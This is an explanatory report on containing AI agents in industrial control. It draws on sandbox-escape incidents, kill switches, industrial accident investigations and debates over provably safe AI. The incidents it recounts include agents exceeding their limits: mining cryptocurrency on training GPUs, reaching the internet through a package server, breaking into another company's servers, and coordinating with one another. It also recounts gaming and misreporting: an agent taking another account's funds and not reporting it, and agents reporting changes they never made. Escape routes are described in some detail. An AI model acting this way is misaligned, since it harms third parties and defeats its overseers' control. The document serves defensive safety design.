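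The first alert came early one morning from the cloud provider's firewall, which had detected attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with the agent's logs and found that they matched episodes in which the agent had run code. The team does not report how long the mining went on or how many GPU-hours it used.

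The invented plant's cap might not have stopped this, because the team had already assigned the GPUs to training and the agent could mine on them without exceeding any total. To tell mining from forecasting, the plant's owners would have to check which programs run on the GPUs, for example by comparing them with an approved list. The firewall could detect the mining only because the mining produced network traffic. It would have missed an unapproved calculation that sent nothing out.

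The team responded by adding tasks with security traps to the agent's training, along with examples of how to complete them safely. This may make such behaviour rarer, but it leaves the agent as the only check on itself, so a plant would still need a separate limit.

### Test runs that pooled their work

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Their sandboxes had no internet access and could connect only to an internal server for installing software packages. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it applies to its products in order to measure the models' full abilities.

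The agents used the package server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, including one for storing data.

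CyberScoop traces the trouble to 8 May, two months earlier, when an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and some of the internet access |
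| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity brings down the package server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but agents regain internet access and resume their messages |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to the agents |

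OpenAI's alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. By then, Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents had detected the intrusion. A team at OpenAI had seen early signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They removed the routes they knew of, but the agents found others.

The agents were allowed to contact the package server, which could make connections that they could not. At the invented plant, any of the 40 machines that forwards messages could become a similar route out, so the owners would have to limit which machines the agent may contact and what each machine may do for it.

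The messages also gave the agents access to more computing power than any one of them had. OpenAI reports that they pooled work and computing power across separate test runs, so an agent could build on discoveries from other runs. No run had to exceed its own budget for this. Suppose the invented plant's agent used its 1,000 GPU-hours and then obtained results from a neighbour's agent that had used another 1,000. Both meters would show usage within the caps. To prevent this, the owners would need a shared cap for all agents that can communicate, or a limit on the messages between them.

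### Impossible tasks and approval from another agent

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises before the incident, and some of those may have no known solution. These 198 make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that couldn't solve an exercise rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways of finding the answer. Many continued even after they had the correct answer, because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it.

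A plant can create the same situation by setting a production target the agent cannot reach within its limits. In Joo and Kim's trial, an agent that had used up its permitted temperature change kept asking for more until the run ended. An agent with more tools could look for another machine or another source of computing power. Owners should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification in such cases.

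Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and took no part in it. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm systems outside its task. It continued after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A rule that someone other than the agent must approve any increase in compute would not be enough, because this approval came from another agent. The rule should require approval from a named person, through a channel that no agent can write to.

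### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. This monitor is a judge, because it has to interpret the text. It covered many training runs but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI later concluded that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour.

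Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Human review would have been difficult, since a person spending ten seconds on each action would need about 49 hours to read them all.

OpenAI also ran a new evaluation to test the effect of the missing safeguards. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Prompt instructions are weak protection on their own, but this result suggests they can be well worth having alongside a monitor.

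After the incident, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

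A 30-minute limit would suit some of the invented plant's rules better than others. The site's 64 GPUs can use at most 32 GPU-hours in that time, which the owners could probably tolerate. But the inlet can deliver 60 cubic metres in the same time, so the tank needs a shield that acts without waiting for anyone.

### Money from somebody else's account

An agent can also get around a budget by spending other people's funds. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a case from an OpenAI report. A coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol had to install programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It lacked the funds to pay the network's fees, so it took some from someone else's account. It then completed the task without reporting what it had done. Sepolia's currency has no monetary value, so the direct harm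 was negligible.

At a plant, an agent that had used up its computing budget might find a contractor's cloud password in a shared folder and rent GPUs with it. The plant's meter and bank account would show nothing unusual, because the contractor would get the bill. A formal quota can limit only the hours it counts, so the monitor would also have to check whose account each order uses and refuse any account the owners had not assigned to the agent.

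### An alert within minutes and a stop hours later

On 20 September 2026, another research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report. The agent had to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. It asked the chatbot a question about the capital of France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more questions.

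This time the alarm worked, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The equivalent at a plant would be an alarm that sounded and a trip, or automatic shutdown, that failed. In two and a half hours, the invented plant's inlet could deliver 300 cubic metres, three times what the tank holds.

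OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the training, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the model reaching the internet, but the first assumption was wrong, like the assumption behind the tank's shield that the valve would always close in three minutes. OpenAI reported that the training process already penalised this behaviour. A penalty makes an action less likely in future, but it comes after the action, so it cannot replace a shield.

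OpenAI ended that model's training and added blocks at two independent layers. It also paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had its own agents attack the training environment, where it had kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection, and these weaknesses gave them some access to the internet.

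A monitored plant needs those same connections, because the monitor has to read sensors, keep a log and confirm who sent each command. Owners who test only the route that carries the agent's commands could miss a way for the agent to get out through the logging system.

### A halt within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a broader set of protections in *Managing frontier AI risk*, covering training models to behave as intended, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The company's most capable models now train without live internet access, and its own agents keep testing the containment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

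A separate system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces, carries out the stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Every research job in which an agent uses a model must have an approved safety case. When the job starts, it gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number with each request for output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
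4. To stop the job, a monitor or a researcher sends its number to Control Room, and the software then refuses the job's requests.

Control Room applies an exact rule outside the agent's own software. OpenAI put it there because its research code is spread over many projects and changes often, while all requests for model output pass through a few central programs. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those programs reuse recent approvals from a cache instead of checking with Control Room every time. If Control Room fails, the programs reject all requests.

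CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitor has decided to stop the job. A working Control Room could have saved most of the two and a half hours in September. It would have done little about the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when nobody had given an order to stop. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job, so outsiders cannot judge how much work is lost because of it.

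At a plant, cutting off the model's output would not be enough, because a pump that an agent has already started can keep running, as can the research process behind a halted job. The invented tank would gain about 1.2 cubic metres in 35 seconds and then keep filling, so the halt needs a fallback, as a shield's refusal does. The plant also needs a fallback for when the halt system itself breaks down, because refusing everything is then sensible for research but not for a process that needs continuous control.

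Stopping an agent also leaves its earlier changes in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test run at OpenAI, another model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Before restarting a stopped agent, plant owners should replace any passwords it could have read and compare the PLC programs with trusted copies.

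A plant also cannot copy OpenAI's strictest measure, which is to cut the agent off from the internet and most other systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, explains that once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work, it can have access to the internet, internal messages and company code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring. A plant agent is in a similar position, because it needs connections to machines and perhaps to suppliers to do its job.

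### How complete the reports are

Most of these accounts come from the companies responsible and can change as an investigation continues. On 21 July, OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated and said its own security team had discovered the activity. The August account added that a team had seen warning signs in May and that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The July statement also described the models as focused on solving the exercises, but the August account said some had stopped working on their own exercises and were collecting access and credentials for the group.

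Doan mentions similar breaches by models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI also reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test began on 25 July, and on 3 August the institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the test's permitted scope. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

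Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if a court accepted that number, calculating a rate would require the number of comparable runs, which could be in the thousands or the millions. Those runs would also have to resemble a plant agent's work. Many of OpenAI's runs were hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, which probably made attacks more likely than they would be in a factory.

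The reports are stronger evidence that agents can take such actions without being asked, since one well-documented case is enough to show this. ROME's case is especially useful because the agent's tasks did not require it to attack anything.

These incidents also give some indication of which monitors are useful. A firewall detected ROME's traffic, and an alert about credentials exposed the agents at OpenAI. The first alarm didn't come from a meter of GPU use in either case. This doesn't prove that network monitors are better, because reports include only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that ran its own calculations on GPUs it was allowed to use might never appear in a report.

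### Tests of whether models can obtain computing power

Unlike reports of what some agents did unasked, capability tests measure what models can do when told to. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers, including obtaining money and computing power. Models at the time could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass the identity checks some services require. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

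Those results are a poor guide to the limits of current models. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gained control of servers at two companies without renting any. The tests also gave each model a short, separate task, whereas an agent running a plant may work for months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long tasks. Its use revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and added monitoring of whole runs.

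The identity checks that held back the models in RepliBench may do little to protect an industrial plant. If the owners let the agent order from a cloud provider through the company's account, a person has already passed those checks, and the agent can rent GPUs with an ordinary purchase order.

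## Accident reports: industrial protection that failed, was switched off or did harm

A shield keeps a process within limits only if its model covers what the plant can do, its measurements are right, its fallback works and nothing can bypass it. Each of these conditions has failed at industrial sites that had no AI agent. Official investigators spent months or years working out why, so the failures are documented in far more detail than anything from trials of agents.

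### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was designed to trigger three alarms as the tank filled. Above these alarm levels, an independent high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major hazards, describes what happened next.

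At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck and showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's three alarms could sound. The high-level switch didn't respond either. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour grew to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the cloud and told the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the nearby industrial estate was almost empty that early on a Sunday.

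The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal made the switch ready for use. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the same model could also detect low levels, which required the opposite movement. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor who installed the switch thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off, so even after a successful test, the lever could be left in, or fall into, the position that disabled the switch.

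The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. HSE warns about this kind of shared dependence in its guidance on common-cause failures.

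Comparing the gauge reading with the flow of petrol into the tank could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the rate until shortly before the explosion, the tank gained about 1.5 percent of its capacity every ten minutes, unless tankers were drawing from it at the same time. The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. But the supervisors could not see the flow in that pipeline. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, the gauge system had a function that compared a tank's intended movement with its measured one, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

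The invented plant's monitor could easily make this comparison. With the inlet fully open and the outlet drawing at most 1 cubic metre a minute, the tank must gain at least 1 cubic metre a minute. If the reading stays flat for two minutes, the monitor can treat the sensor as faulty and shut the inlet.

### An alarm that sounded at nearly every startup

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. An alarm set at 72 percent of this span came on at 3:09 a.m., during the first filling, and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. A second alarm, set slightly higher and wired separately, never sounded, and nobody noticed that it had failed.

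The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reviewed computer records from 19 startups over five years, including the fatal one. The liquid level in the tower had passed the high alarm 65 times, and the tower had run for more than 50 hours with the alarm on. In 15 of the 19 startups, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, so the operators could not tell how much was in the tower. The written procedure set the level at 50 percent, but the operators went higher because a low level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid, a danger they understood much better than overfilling. Managers had not treated any of the earlier startups as abnormal.

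An alarm that comes on at nearly every startup doesn't help operators tell a dangerous startup from an ordinary one. On the day of the accident, the transmitter also falsely reassured the operators by showing that the liquid level was falling when it was rising. Once liquid covered the transmitter completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower heated up.

| Time | Reading, percent of span | Level the reading implied | Actual level, as CSB later calculated |
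|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

As at Buncefield, comparing the flows would have revealed the problem. The control system wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, but even that was only a fifth of the 20,000 coming in. The operator's screen for the outgoing product did not show the incoming flow, and the procedure included no step for comparing them.

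The operator began opening the outlet at 12:42 p.m., and liquid started to leave at 12:59. Draining is normally the right response to an overfull tower, but here the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents heated quickly, expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 they spilled over the top. Draining the tower two hours earlier would probably have been safe. Engineers can likewise vouch for a shield's fallback only when it starts from a state they have checked.

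The tower's three relief valves then opened and released about 196,500 litres of liquid. This relieved the pressure in the tower, but the liquid went to a drum that was too small to hold it, and some shot out of the drum's vent stack. The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All those killed had been working in or near trailers that BP had placed beside the unit.

The tower had no automatic device to stop the feed at a high level, so stopping it depended on people responding to alarms. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor told them there was no time to continue and then signed off the checks as complete. Instead of relying on a signature, a monitor could block an agent from starting a unit until the test equipment itself had recorded a pass for each instrument.

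### Malicious software in the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers put malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a US indictment alleging that the attackers wanted to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. This would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby.

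Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The indictment only alleges who was responsible, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also describes a safe shutdown that led the owners to discover the malicious software.

The first shutdown came in June and the second in August. An article circulated by InfoSec News reports that the refinery blamed the first on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second. That gave the attackers about two more months. Plant owners should treat an unexplained trip as possible tampering until they have found its cause.

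An attack like Triton also undermines the usual reliability calculations, which assume that the controller and its protection fail independently. Somebody who can disable the protection and then push the process past its safe limits makes both fail together. An agent without hostile intentions could do the same if it could edit the safety controllers' programs, because it might treat repeated trips as a fault and change the programs to stop them. Its credentials and network connections should therefore give it no way to change those controllers.

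### Generators that disconnected to protect themselves

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report of the European investigation, which found many interacting causes, the central one being voltage control.

Generators have protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment. Many of the Spanish generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of them disconnected, the voltage rose for the rest.

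Earlier safety measures had made the grid more vulnerable. In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low. They had to reconnect the reactors manually and did not have time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
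| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
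| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Spain's rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was almost no margin. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. EPRI, an electricity research institute, adds that many renewable plants shared substations, so one protective device could disconnect several plants together.

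During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the grid, worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 110 percent of its nominal value for 16 seconds, too short to count as a violation on the European incident scale, which has a 30-second threshold.

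The same thing can happen with shields on a single site. Suppose a pump sends 6 cubic metres a minute to three tanks like the invented one, 2 to each, and each tank has its own shield that blocks filling at 85 or above. When the first tank fills up, its shield shuts the inlet, and the other two then receive 3 cubic metres a minute each. The second tank is just under 85, so its shield lets it fill for one more minute. The tank reaches almost 88, and another 4.5 cubic metres enter while the valve closes, bringing it to almost 92.5. Each shield is correct for a tank on its own, but with the extra flow the threshold should have been 82.5.

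Engineers can avoid this by calculating the shields together, but that is difficult when different companies own the equipment. Even the blackout's investigators lacked some of the data they needed. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* quotes their panel as saying that, without the missing fault records, it could not explain why some generators had disconnected.

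### False trips, bypasses and too many alarms

A false trip is a shutdown that the process did not need. Such trips can be dangerous as well as expensive, as the generators that disconnected too early in Spain show. They can also comply with the rules. WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024* describes a protective trip in Australia that cut the output of all four units of a coal-fired power station to zero within 45 seconds. The grid operator called the response undesirable but found that it met the station's performance standards.

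Plants can reduce both false trips and missed ones by installing three sensors and acting when two agree. If each sensor has a 2 percent chance of being stuck when needed, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are stuck is about 0.12 percent. One faulty sensor also can't cause a false trip on its own. The benefit shrinks if a contractor makes the same mistake on all three.

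Protection can stay bypassed or missing for a long time. The Competent Authority found that another busy petrol tank at Buncefield had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months. If a switch works 99 times in 100 when it is in place but is missing for nine months in every five years, the chance that it fails to act when needed rises from 1 percent to about 16 percent. Somebody can bypass a software monitor just as easily by setting it to log violations without blocking them during maintenance and forgetting to change it back. Owners could make this setting expire automatically and stop the agent from sending commands while the setting is active.

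Alarms can also arrive too late and all at once. At Texas City, the control system registered hundreds of alarms in the same second as the explosion. One was the drum's high-level alarm, although liquid had been flowing into the drum for more than five minutes.

All these figures come from sites that had an accident or a serious disturbance. They show that such faults can last for months, but not how common they are across industry. A plant can measure its own rates by recording its trips, the share that proved false, and the hours its protection was bypassed.

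### Accidents that did not happen

Protection also worked in some of these events. The safety controllers that Triton attacked shut the refinery down before anyone was hurt. In 2025, the lines between Spain and France disconnected 24 seconds after the transformer near Granada, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) states that the rest of the European grid experienced no disturbance. In 2021, Spain and Portugal separated from the European grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) found no major damage.

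Most successes leave much less evidence. In two Texas City startups between the beginning of 2003 and the accident, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened. If so, they worked as intended, and nobody investigated either event. Even with good records, it can be hard to tell what a protective device prevented. When a switch shuts the inlet of a nearly full tank, for example, an operator might have been about to shut it anyway.

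Accident reports make protection look less reliable than it is. Imagine 1,000 plants that each need their protection once a year, with protection that fails one time in a hundred. It would prevent 990 accidents a year, and the public investigations would cover the ten it didn't prevent. Such reports are good evidence of how protection can fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails.

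### Replacing the operators with an agent

Some causes of these accidents were specific to people. The Texas City operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the night shift described its work in a single vague line in the logbook. Buncefield's supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the display for Tank 912 was behind several others. Software doesn't get tired and can compare the flows for every tank each second. A short conventional program is enough for this, so these accidents are a reason to automate the check but not necessarily to use an AI agent.

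Poor handovers could still occur with agents. In Joo and Kim's trial, some agents reported changes they had never made, and anyone taking over from them would have started with false information about the plant.

An AI agent could also pick up the operators' habit of ignoring limits from plant data. An agent trained on the Texas City records would learn that overfilling the tower was normal and had never caused an explosion. A monitor would allow overfilling too if engineers set its limits to the range in which the plant had previously run without an accident. Someone has to judge which of those earlier runs avoided an accident only by luck.

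An agent might be too slow to help in a crisis. Runs in the simulated fault-recovery experiments took 33 to 52 seconds on average, while Spain's grid went from the first major disconnection to separation from France in 24 seconds.

Removing people from a site also removes observers who don't depend on its instruments. At Buncefield, people saw the vapour cloud while the control room's display still showed a steady level. A site with few staff would need gas detectors or cameras to detect such a cloud, with their own connection to the shutdown system so that a warning doesn't have to pass through the agent.

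## Arguments about agents more capable than their monitors

The operators at Buncefield and Texas City were not looking for gaps in their plants' protection, but an AI agent that understood a plant better than the people who designed it might find such gaps while trying to raise production. No trial on a real plant has tested a monitor against such an agent, and a trial might not show whether the monitor would work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system could recognise a test environment and behave well only there. For now, the case for or against monitors for such agents rests mostly on argument.

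### Gaps that any agent can hit and gaps that take skill to find

A monitor that blocks a list of harmful actions lets through any harmful action missing from the list. This is true for every agent, even a program that picks commands at random. A separate, stronger claim is that a capable agent will reliably find the missing actions.

Suppose a monitor's rules cover 70 of the 80 harmful actions that a weak agent could take. If a more capable agent could take those 80 and another 80 that nobody thought of, the same rules would cover only 44 percent of the harmful actions available to it.

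The weaker claim requires only that the list be incomplete, and the hazard studies give good reason to expect that it is. The stronger claim requires an agent that can discover new options and keeps searching after a refusal. OpenAI's test agents did this to some extent in July 2026, when they found new routes to the internet after staff closed the old ones.

An allowlist is more robust because it blocks commands to every unlisted machine, however many the agent discovers. But the agent can still combine permitted commands in harmful ways. If each of the invented plant's 40 machines is either on or off, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the designers have seen almost none of them in operation. A high-level switch protects the tank whichever combination fills it, but only because someone anticipated overfilling and installed one.

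### Admitting only actions proved safe

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want a monitor to refuse every action that lacks a proof of safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for provably safe systems in 2023, and both worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on the 2024 paper that defined the approach. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
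- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces evidence, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the approach does not always require certainty. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

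The shield for the invented tank already has all three parts on a small scale. Its designers had to do the difficult mathematics themselves, but a capable agent could do that work and give the result to a much simpler checker. Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument for software in *Prediction*. It doesn't matter if a language model produces a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

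The tank example shows how much easier it can be to check a barrier function than to find one. Somebody has to come up with h = 90 − v − 0.75q², where v is the volume and q is the flow. To check it, a program needs to confirm that closing the valve always stops h from falling. The inflow lowers h by q per minute. A closing valve reduces the flow by ⅔ of a cubic metre per minute every minute, which raises h by 1.5q × ⅔ = q per minute. The two effects cancel, so the function passes. If the agent proposed h = 90 − v instead, h would keep falling while the valve closes, and the checker would reject the function.

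For a large plant, an agent might search for weeks for a suitable function. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls such functions certificates and expects AI to search for them while the checker stays small and trusted. An agent far more capable than its monitor then gains no advantage from being more capable, as long as the checker works and the statement to be proved is the right one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for calculation over trial and error, but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers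 mostly rely on estimates with generous margins.

Some supporters want the law to require such guarantees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is illegal.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The British research agency ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

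ARIA has since changed the programme's funding and aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had cancelled a planned effort to train specialised models because general-purpose models were improving so fast. Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that effort had gone into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

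ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's total funding as £59 million. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One of their subjects is how to contain AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, but the first-phase projects will run to completion. The programme ends in late 2027.

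This decision is little evidence about whether proofs would work for an industrial plant. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and Ammann still lists industrial process control among the possible applications. One design in the new thesis combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, much like the Simplex architecture. But without the second call, the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical plants than originally planned.

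Its work on security could still help the invented plant. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could enforce the plant's allowlist of 40 machines and have fewer software flaws for an agent or an intruder to exploit.

### Proofs about a model of the plant

Sceptics object that a proof covers a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and supports formal methods in general, would rather researchers spent the time asking directly which threats worry them and why.

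The worn valve in the invented tank example illustrates this objection. The proof assumes that the valve closes in 3 minutes, so it stays mathematically valid after the valve slows down but no longer applies to the tank.

Harm to people and machines outside the plant is much harder to model. To prove that a message will not damage any equipment there, the agent would need a model of every computer the message could reach, including faults that the computers' owners don't know about. A cautious model could assume that any message might cause damage, but the monitor would then have to block every message. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines for making DNA should first prove that the DNA is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know enough about human cells to write the necessary model.

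Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm for a particular setting. A setting-specific definition suits the tank, where an unsafe volume can be defined as "90 cubic metres or more", but it would help far less with an instruction such as "do not disturb the neighbours".

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large to verify. This is a strong objection to trying to prove the agent itself safe, but it matters less for a shield, which checks only the agent's commands.

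Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental. One argument is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers don't have to solve every case. They can choose equipment and control software that are easy to verify, and reject an agent's plan if nobody can find a proof for it in time. They would lose some good plans and still need a fallback for the process while the agent searched.

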